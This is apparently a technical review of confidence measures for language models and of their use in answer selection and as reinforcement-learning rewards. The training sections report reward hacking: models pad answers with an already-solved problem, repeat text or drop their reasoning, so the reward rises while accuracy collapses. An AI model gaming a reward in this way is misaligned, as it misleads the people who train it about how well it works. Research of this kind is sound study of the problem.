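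Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random draw would give a different answer. They exclude systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data or consistent failures of reasoning. These have a different cause and leave no disagreement to measure, because semantic entropy is zero when every sample has the same meaning, even if that meaning is false. Their test set still contained systematic errors, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

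### The three measures on factual questions

Few studies compare all three measures on factual questions. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) does so for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 100 questions from each dataset. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the model's response was correct. Each question had one sampled response, and a larger model judged whether it was correct.

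| Dataset | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Self-certainty | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.660 | 0.672 | 0.696 | 0.630 | 0.637 |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 0.640 | 0.652 | 0.674 | 0.598 | 0.656 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.651 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.569 | 0.678 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.556 | 0.548 | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.526 |
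| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.534 | 0.527 | 0.544 | 0.586 | 0.514 |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.480 | 0.464 | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.514 |
| CoQA (conversations) | 0.561 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.510 | 0.561 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.496 | 0.462 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.584 |
| Average | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.571 | 0.549 | 0.584 |

With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so most differences within a row mean little. The CoQA row means almost nothing, because Mistral got only about five of those questions wrong.

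Across the eight datasets, the column for mean token entropy has a correlation of 0.95 with the column for sequence probability and 0.90 with the column for self-certainty. All three measures give some indication of whether answers to trivia questions and search queries are correct, but none for questions on scientific papers or grade-school maths. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, entropy and both forms of likelihood were close to chance. Self-certainty did slightly better, but this could easily be luck because there were only about 20 wrong answers.

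Self-certainty had the lowest average, although it was the best measure in Kang and colleagues' best-of-N tests. One possible reason is that this experiment compares answers to different questions rather than to the same one. Uncertainty about a fact may also often be between only two or three names, as in distribution B, and self-certainty largely misses that pattern. The software could also be the cause, because Hamidieh and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9, and some implementations of self-certainty drop the tokens that top-p excludes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

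Two other studies found that semantic entropy predicted correctness much better than the token measures. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.826 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.646 for sequence likelihood. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports 0.806 for semantic entropy in one comparison, 0.692 for sequence probability, 0.672 for mean token entropy and 0.664 for perplexity. In the Mistral experiment, however, semantic entropy did worse than mean token entropy on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy therefore usually does better on factual questions, but not with every model and set-up. The three token measures differ much less from one another.

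Hamidieh and colleagues' own method adds the disagreement among several models from different developers to the variation within one model's answers. It averaged 0.718 on the eight datasets above. The disagreement term was most useful where a model's own answers hardly varied. Even among the 5% of responses with the least variation, wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than right answers did.

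The method also helped two larger commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For GPT-4o, variation within the model's own answers gave an AUROC of 0.59, and adding the other model's answers raised it to 0.70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same addition raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58. Like the result on self-consistent errors, these gains suggest that the best evidence that a confident answer is wrong comes from outside the model that gave it.

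### Why more responses help most on hard problems

Kang and colleagues ran best-of-N with self-certainty on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH, using 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses. Extra responses improved accuracy more on harder problems, both with this method and with Borda voting. They give the results only as a chart and conclude from them that the methods are effective on harder problems.

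The pattern doesn't require self-certainty to be any better at judging hard problems. Suppose that a score has a within-question AUROC of 0.615, the average for token confidence in Zhou and colleagues' data, and that correct and incorrect responses have normally distributed scores with equal spread. Best-of-N would then have these accuracies:

| Question | One response | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
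| Easy | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| Hard | 10% | 16% | 22% |

Going from 8 responses to 64 raises accuracy by less than two points on the easy question and about six on the hard one, although the score ranks responses equally well on both. The easy question gains less because its accuracy is already near the maximum.

The trend has to reverse for the hardest problems, because selection can help only when some sampled answers are right and others are wrong, and the model may never find the right answer to these problems. The difficulty of MATH was probably favourable for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was right about half the time overall.

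Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured this limit with three stronger reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. Majority voting over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time, so a perfect selector could have gained 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the sample contained the right answer in only 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%), so no confidence score could have found it in the other 57%.

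Getting past that limit requires new answers. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the problem and replaced the majority answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and made no right answers wrong. Applying the same rule to eight more reasoning responses from the same model hardly ever changed the result. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses usually did not agree on an answer.

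### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting by itself seldom recovers from a wrong majority. In Althoubi's data, when fewer than half of the eight responses to a problem were right, the most common answer was still correct 14.4% of the time for models without reasoning and 9.8% for models with it. That difference could be due to chance. Reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 37% to 14%, averaged over the two Qwen3 models and five benchmarks.

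A confidence score would be most valuable on these problems if it favoured a correct minority answer. The formulas suggest that the three measures behave differently there. For example, when a model answers a question with a single token and no reasoning, every response comes from the same distribution, so entropy and self-certainty are the same for all of them and can't be used to choose between them. Likelihood is highest for the most probable token, which is also the answer the model gives most often, so choosing by likelihood repeats the majority's mistake.

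When responses include written reasoning, their contexts differ, so all three scores can differ between them. Likelihood still somewhat favours the majority answer, because text that the model produces often is by definition more probable. Self-certainty has no fixed relation to frequency, so it could favour a minority answer, whether correct or wrong.

Some evidence comes from questions where the responses disagree. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) divided questions about audio recordings into three groups by how much 16 responses agreed, and compared majority voting with voting that used self-certainty.

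| Agreement between responses | Accuracy of majority voting | Gain from using self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| High | 67% | negligible |
| Medium | 43% | 1.2 to 2.4 points |
| Low | 32% | 2.1 to 2.8 points |

The gains are largest where voting is least reliable, but small compared with the number of remaining errors. Low agreement doesn't always mean the majority is wrong, and a wrong majority can be nearly unanimous. A direct test would compute within-question AUROC for all three measures on mixed questions whose most common answer is wrong. Ma and Zhang tested no confidence score, and Althoubi tested entropy and log-probability as vote weights but not self-certainty.

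### Tuning self-certainty to one kind of problem

Kang and colleagues' other version of self-certainty, mentioned earlier, replaces the uniform distribution with token frequencies from the model's own answers to the MATH training problems. If q_j is the frequency of token j, the score at one position is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q_j log(q_j / p_j).

The table gives best-of-N accuracy in a single trial.

| Reference distribution | MATH, N = 8 | MATH, N = 64 | GSM8K, N = 8 | GSM8K, N = 64 |
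|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 54.60% | 56.46% | 87.19% | 88.55% |
| Token frequencies from MATH | 54.70% | 56.78% | 85.97% | 86.35% |

On MATH, the tuned version was ahead by 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is too little to matter. On GSM8K, it lost 2.2 points with 64 responses, and going from 8 to 64 responses added 0.4 points instead of 1.4. Kang and colleagues attribute the loss to the difference between the two kinds of problem and recommend keeping the uniform distribution.

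The loss is notable because the two datasets are similar. Both consist of maths problems in English, and the model was more accurate on GSM8K than on MATH. The experiment shows that tuning the score to one dataset can make it worse on another. It provides less evidence about inputs that are unfamiliar to the model itself, since grade-school word problems are hardly unfamiliar to it.

### Moving to other subjects and formats

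In their usual form, the measures have no settings fitted to one dataset that might not suit another. Methods that learn from examples don't have this advantage. Farquhar and colleagues tested a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, and it predicted errors less well when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

A measure that needs no training can still work on one subject and fail on another, because the model's probabilities may reflect correctness better in some subjects. In the Mistral comparison, the AUROC of mean token entropy ranged from 0.46 on grade-school maths to 0.70 on trivia, and self-certainty and sequence probability followed nearly the same pattern. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, every method, including semantic entropy and the trained classifiers, did much worse on a set of medical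 questions than on trivia. The measures therefore seem to fail largely on the same subjects.

Althoubi's results vary even more. For a single model, the AUROC of entropy at the answer tokens ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks. At the low end, wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones, so a user who had checked the score on one benchmark could have been misled by it on another. Entropy over the final answers of eight responses was far more stable, and each model's average AUROC was between 0.828 and 0.879. Like semantic entropy, it measures disagreement about the answer and ignores the wording. But it is the same for all responses to a question, so it can't rank them.

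Some of the variation between benchmarks comes from guessing. On a multiple-choice test, a model that doesn't know the answer is still right some of the time, and its lucky guesses look exactly like its unlucky ones. Althoubi calculates how far this limits any confidence score. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *c* the chance of guessing correctly. If the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses on the rest, then

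K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

highest possible AUROC = K/a + ½ (1 − K) c/a.

The first term is the share of correct answers that the model knew, which a perfect confidence score would rank above every wrong answer. The second is the share that were lucky guesses, which even a perfect score could only tie with the wrong answers. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions correctly. By this formula, it knew only 18% of the answers, more than half of its correct answers were guesses, and no confidence score could have an AUROC above about 0.73. A low AUROC on hard multiple-choice questions may therefore be due as much to the test as to the confidence measure.

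### Rankings and thresholds

Unfamiliar text can also shift the scores without changing their order. Suppose a question's rare technical vocabulary raises the average entropy of every response to it by 0.1. Best-of-N and Borda voting are unaffected, but a rule that accepts answers only below a fixed entropy will reject more of them, including correct ones. Other fixed thresholds, such as the stopping rule in TACS, can cause the same kind of error.

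Althoubi observed a similar effect when moving between families of models. A predictor that combined six signals ranked answers nearly as well on a new family as on the one it was fitted on, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86 in five of six cases. Its probability estimates transferred less well. The predictor fitted on Gemma-3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3 itself.

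The effect of changing the language is harder to assess from these experiments. When Legrand and colleagues tested models in Danish, the accuracy of the final answers was low to begin with and improved a great deal when they chose steps by self-certainty. The score therefore remained useful in a language the models handled badly, but final accuracy doesn't show whether self-certainty separated right from wrong responses as well in Danish as in English, or whether entropy and likelihood would have done the same.

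## Confidence as a training reward

A confidence score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-N selection and voting, changes the model so that it writes high-scoring responses more often. Several groups tried this in 2025, and small models got better at maths without an answer key. With longer training, though, accuracy usually fell while the reward kept rising, and how training failed depended on the confidence measure.

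### How Intuitor works

Reinforcement learning for maths normally gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues replaced that reward with self-certainty and kept the rest of GRPO. They call the method Intuitor. One update works as follows:

1. The model writes seven responses to each of 128 problems.
2. The software computes the self-certainty of each response from the current model's own distributions.
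3. Within each group of seven, it subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits the size of each change, and a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model discourages drift.

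Some older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward on each question. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*).

In Intuitor, self-certainty only determines how much weight each sampled response gets. Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the model's parameters to raise self-certainty directly. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. One possible explanation, based on the formula, is that a model can raise its self-certainty without changing its text, by making tokens it would never write even less likely, as in distribution B. Intuitor, by contrast, can only favour some of the model's own responses over others.

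### What subtracting the group mean removes

Suppose the model writes two responses to an easy question and two to a hard one, and one response in each pair is right.

| Response | Self-certainty | Minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, right | 18.0 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Easy question, wrong | 17.8 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Hard question, right | 15.0 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Hard question, wrong | 15.2 | +0.1 | +1 |

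The easy question's scores are 2.8 higher on average, so the score clearly separates the two questions. That difference does not appear in the last column. Training depends only on the gap of 0.2 within each question, and in this example the right answer scores higher on one question and the wrong answer scores higher on the other.

GRPO therefore uses confidence scores only to rank answers to the same question, which they do less well than separating easy questions from hard ones. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the within-question AUROC was 0.615 for token confidence and 0.532 for entropy. As a rough estimate of how little guidance this gives, suppose that half of a large group's responses are right and that right and wrong responses have normally distributed scores with equal spread. An answer key would give right responses an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. A score with an AUROC of 0.615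 would give them +0.2 and −0.2 on average, and one with an AUROC of 0.532 only +0.06 and −0.06. The rest of each response's advantage would be unrelated to correctness.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences in confidence count as much as large ones. With an answer key, the responses in a group all get the same reward if they are all right or all wrong, and GRPO makes no update. Confidence scores almost always differ a little, so GRPO updates the model even when every response is wrong, and it can then only reinforce one wrong response over another.

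### Results against an answer key

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. These are accuracies in percent, from greedy decoding:

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Untrained | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| | Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| | Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
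| | Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| | Answer key | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| | Self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Untrained | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| | Answer key | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| | Self-certainty | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

In maths, rewarding self-certainty worked slightly worse than rewarding agreement with the answer key on the 3-billion-parameter model, and as well or better on the larger two. The two rewards gave nearly identical results on OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from a different developer. Rewarding responses at random severely damaged the 3-billion-parameter model, so training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

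Some of the improvement must come from learning to give a usable answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K (74.7% when trained with the answer key), but before training it mostly produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model also scored lower on GSM8K than the untrained 3-billion-parameter one, which is hard to explain by arithmetic ability.

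The improvement also came early. After ten updates, training with self-certainty had brought the 3-billion-parameter model to 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, both slightly higher than its final results. Training with the answer key had reached only 75.8% and 59.6% by then, but kept improving. Zhao and colleagues present the fast start as an advantage of a reward that covers every token. The remaining self-certainty updates, nearly 50 in one pass through the problems, did not raise the maths scores any further.

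They report that training on self-certainty transfers better from maths to code than training on the answer key, but the evidence is mixed. On LiveCodeBench, self-certainty clearly beat the answer key for the 3-billion-parameter model and for Qwen2.5-1.5B (9.9% against 5.6%), but not for the two larger models. The 3-billion-parameter model's lead also depends on the strength of the KL penalty. With no penalty, it scored 8.1%, lower than before training. On CRUXEval-O, self-certainty led by about four points for both larger models and by more for the 3-billion-parameter model, but trailed by three points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

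Training the 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems, without running any tests, gave the same 15.3% on LiveCodeBench as training it on maths, so the gain on that benchmark probably comes from general habits. In a sample of ten programming questions, the model first learned to write valid code and later to reason in words before writing it.

### A frozen scorer and one that updates

Intuitor computes self-certainty with the model it is training, so the scorer changes after every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with a frozen scorer, the original base model.

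With the frozen scorer, responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed at around the 100th update. The model had learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its response. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so adding easy, predictable text raises it even if the answer to the original question is no better. With the updating scorer, training remained stable.

Zhao and colleagues' work on larger models suggests that updating the scorer does not prevent this kind of exploitation, although they conclude that it does. With the original settings, the 7-billion-parameter model solved the given problem and then moved on to an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and did it more as training went on, even though the scorer was updating. They stabilized training with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 responses per problem. An updating scorer may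 make exploitation slower or less likely, but padding a response with easy text raises its average score whichever version of the model computes it.

"Learning to Reason without External Rewards" reports that self-certainty separated right from wrong MATH500 responses more clearly after Intuitor training than after training with the answer key. The comparison pools responses to different questions, so the clearer separation may mean that the Intuitor-trained model's confidence follows question difficulty more closely.

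### Entropy and likelihood as rewards

Two other 2025 papers rewarded responses with low token entropy, and both report better reasoning without labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues) calls its method EM-RL, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues) calls its method RENT. EM-RL also has a version that rewards the log-probability of the response.

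Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that entropy near the end of the response, especially at the final answer, correlated with accuracy more strongly than entropy near the beginning. Zhou and colleagues later found similarly that confidence predicts correctness late in a response. A reward that averages over the whole response therefore gives most of its weight to tokens that contain little information about correctness.

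Zhao and colleagues tested these alternatives in their own set-up:

- With negative entropy as the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B soon wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. This model already repeated itself before training.
- Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy with negative entropy as with self-certainty. Over two passes through the data, accuracy then declined steadily with entropy and stayed near the peak with self-certainty.
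- With total log-probability, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became very short and its accuracy collapsed.
- With mean log-probability, Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses became too long and training broke down.

Entropy ranks answers to the same question poorly. If it can still match self-certainty's peak, as in the second result, the early gains may not require much information about which answer is right. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, which He and colleagues discuss, is that confidence rewards first teach the model the correct output format, but later suppress the uncertain words that introduce a new step or a change of approach, which harms its reasoning.

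### Five rewards on one model

The three researchers who proposed self-certainty also co-wrote the Intuitor paper, so an independent comparison is useful. He et al. compared five rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, tuning the settings separately for each reward. They measured accuracy on three competition benchmarks over one pass through the training problems.

| Reward | What happened |
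|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Majority vote (1 for matching the most common answer) | Slow decline |
| Total probability of the response | Very short responses |
| Negative mean token entropy | Repetition |
| Mean log-probability | Repetition |

The third reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so it strongly favours short responses, and the model learns to skip the reasoning.

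The two rewards that led to repetition are both averages over tokens. If a 100-token response has a mean entropy of 0.40, adding 300 tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.01 each raises the total entropy from 40 to 43 but lowers the mean to 0.11, so the reward is much higher. Mean log-probability improves in the same way, since repeated tokens are highly probable. Dividing by length therefore removes the bias towards short responses but creates an incentive for long, predictable ones.

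A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so padding doesn't raise it. The reward fails when the most common answer is wrong, because training then makes that answer more common. He and colleagues found that in longer runs with this reward, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Even with their most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

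Self-certainty is harder to explain, because it is also an average over tokens and the frozen-scorer experiment shows that padding can raise it. He and colleagues suggest that pushing distributions away from uniform is less aggressive than maximizing probability directly, but the formula alone doesn't show why that should prevent repetition. Kang and colleagues' selection experiment suggests a better explanation. Many of their responses without an answer were repetitive, and these had good perplexity but low self-certainty. If the same is true of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, self-certainty would penalize the repetition that the other two averages reward.

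Self-certainty may also have declined slowly because it changed the model slowly. In their tuning experiments, He and colleagues found that training with self-certainty remained stable whether the model wrote few or many responses per problem, but accuracy hardly improved. With the other token-based rewards, writing 16 or more responses per problem made training collapse sooner. A KL penalty prevented collapse only with self-certainty. Intuitor used such a penalty, which may partly explain why its results looked stable.

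### Training on a single problem

To see how a confidence reward affects individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 updates, using mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 of the runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

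The result depended on whether the highest-scoring response in each group was usually correct. On the two problems where the model improved, its greedy answer was wrong but the highest-scoring response was usually right, so training moved the model towards the right answer. On the problem where it got worse, the highest-scoring response alternated between right and wrong.

They then trained the model on six problems where the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, again one at a time, and tested it on two other problems. The model became more confident in its errors on the training problems, but its answers to both test problems went from wrong to right. Training on an error can therefore make the model more confident in general, which helps on problems where it already favors the right answer.

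The choice of test problems favoured a positive result, however, because the model's answers to the same two problems had improved when it trained on them directly. He and colleagues therefore already knew that raising the model's confidence would correct those answers. The experiment shows that such transfer can happen, but not how often it helps or harms.

In a larger test that further supports the result, He and colleagues picked 32 problems whose most common answer among 64 responses was wrong and trained the model on them with the majority-vote reward. After 100 updates, accuracy on two competition benchmarks had improved even though the rewarded answers were consistently wrong, so the improvement can't have come from learning correct answers to the training problems.

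### What the sharpening theorem proves

He and colleagues also prove a theorem about the majority-vote reward on one problem. Let p be the probability that a response ends in the most common answer. If an update fully maximized the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model before the update, it would multiply the odds of that answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β). If that factor were 2 and p started at 0.40, three updates would raise p to 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84.

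A real update covers only part of that distance. The proof makes two assumptions:

- The most common answer remains the same throughout training.
- Every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.

Then p approaches 1, and 1 − p eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update. Responses that end in the most common answer keep the same relative probabilities, and the probability of every other response approaches 0.

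The theorem in the main text has a weaker second assumption, which requires only that p increase at every update. That isn't enough, since the sequence 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on increases forever without passing 0.7. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger version.

The first assumption is plausible for large samples but can fail with only eight responses per problem, because chance may then decide which answer is most common. He et al. checked it on four problems with 1,024 responses per update. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the responses rose from 7–15% at the first update to more than 98% after 50 updates.

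The proof does not depend on correctness, so the model comes to reliably give its most common answer to a problem even when that answer is wrong.

The proof also depends on measuring each KL penalty from the previous version of the model. If the penalty were measured from the original model, the odds could grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β) over the whole of training. For β = 0.005, the value in Intuitor, that limit would be e^200, which would hardly restrain training on a reward of 0 or 1 in practice.

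For the other rewards, He and colleagues give only a sketch of a proof. The sketch requires more probable responses to get higher rewards, so it leaves out self-certainty, which doesn't meet that condition. Mean log-probability doesn't meet it either when responses differ in length, because a long response can be far less probable than a short one and still have a higher mean. The theorem is therefore good evidence about majority voting but only an analogy for the confidence measures.

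### Why many problems collapse together

Collapse depends on how many problems are in the training set, which a theorem about one problem can't explain. He et al. trained the same model with the majority-vote reward on sets of different sizes, always for 600 updates. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on what the problems share. In its simplified setup, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The language model's preference between them is the sum of a part specific to that problem and a part common to all problems, which could represent a general bias towards one answer.

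Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering + on one problem and a 60% chance of answering − on another. Majority-vote training pushes the two in opposite directions at equal rates, so their effects on the common part cancel. Now suppose a small random fluctuation shifts both towards +. The first problem's majority grows and the second's shrinks. With three responses per problem, the first then pushes towards + at a rate of 0.067, while the second pushes towards − at only 0.025. The common part therefore moves further towards +, which increases the imbalance.

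This feedback operates only while the model is undecided on the problems, with probabilities between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, a push shared across problems dies out. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers for a larger set. Every update contributes to the part common to all problems regardless of N, so a larger set gives that part more time to grow. Above a critical N, it outweighs the individual preferences and the model gives the same answer to every problem.

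In one set of simulations, the critical size was about 540 problems. Above that size, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the majority-vote reward rose to 99.9%. Ding chose the strength of the common part rather than measuring it in a language model, so it means little that the critical size is close to He and colleagues' threshold.

Ding also trained a small network to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. The network never collapsed when it was built so that no change could move all its answers the same way. Collapses returned when Ding added back a common bias. This supports the proposed cause, but predictions of whether the network would collapse, based on its initial state, were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse.

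All of this concerns majority voting, and nobody appears to have tested the theory on self-certainty or entropy. Those rewards may be more vulnerable to a change shared across problems. In Ding's model, the problems start out balanced, and only chance shifts them in one direction. Repetition lowers average entropy on every problem, so an entropy reward favors it on all of them from the start.

### Why a useful selection score can fail as a reward

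Training can turn a rare flaw in the score into a common one because it changes which responses the model writes, whereas selection only chooses among responses that a fixed model has already written. If one response in 10,000 repeated itself and got an excellent score, such a response would turn up for fewer than 1% of questions in best-of-64. In He and colleagues' set-up, with eight responses to each of about 17,000 problems, it would appear around 14 times in a single pass, and training on each one would make the next more likely.

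An AUROC measured before training is weak evidence about this risk because it averages over the responses the model tends to write at that point, so rare responses barely affect it. Kang and colleagues also excluded responses without a usable answer before selecting by confidence, a filter that a reward based only on confidence lacks.

Random errors in a score partly cancel over thousands of responses, so even a weak tendency to rank right answers higher can add up. This may be how a score that ranks only about 60% of pairs correctly can still improve a model. A consistent bias, such as one toward short or repetitive text, also adds up because it doesn't cancel. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

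These failures took time to develop, which suggests using confidence rewards only briefly. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass with self-certainty and then one pass with the answer key. The model reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the answer key. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards in a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from the answer key alone.
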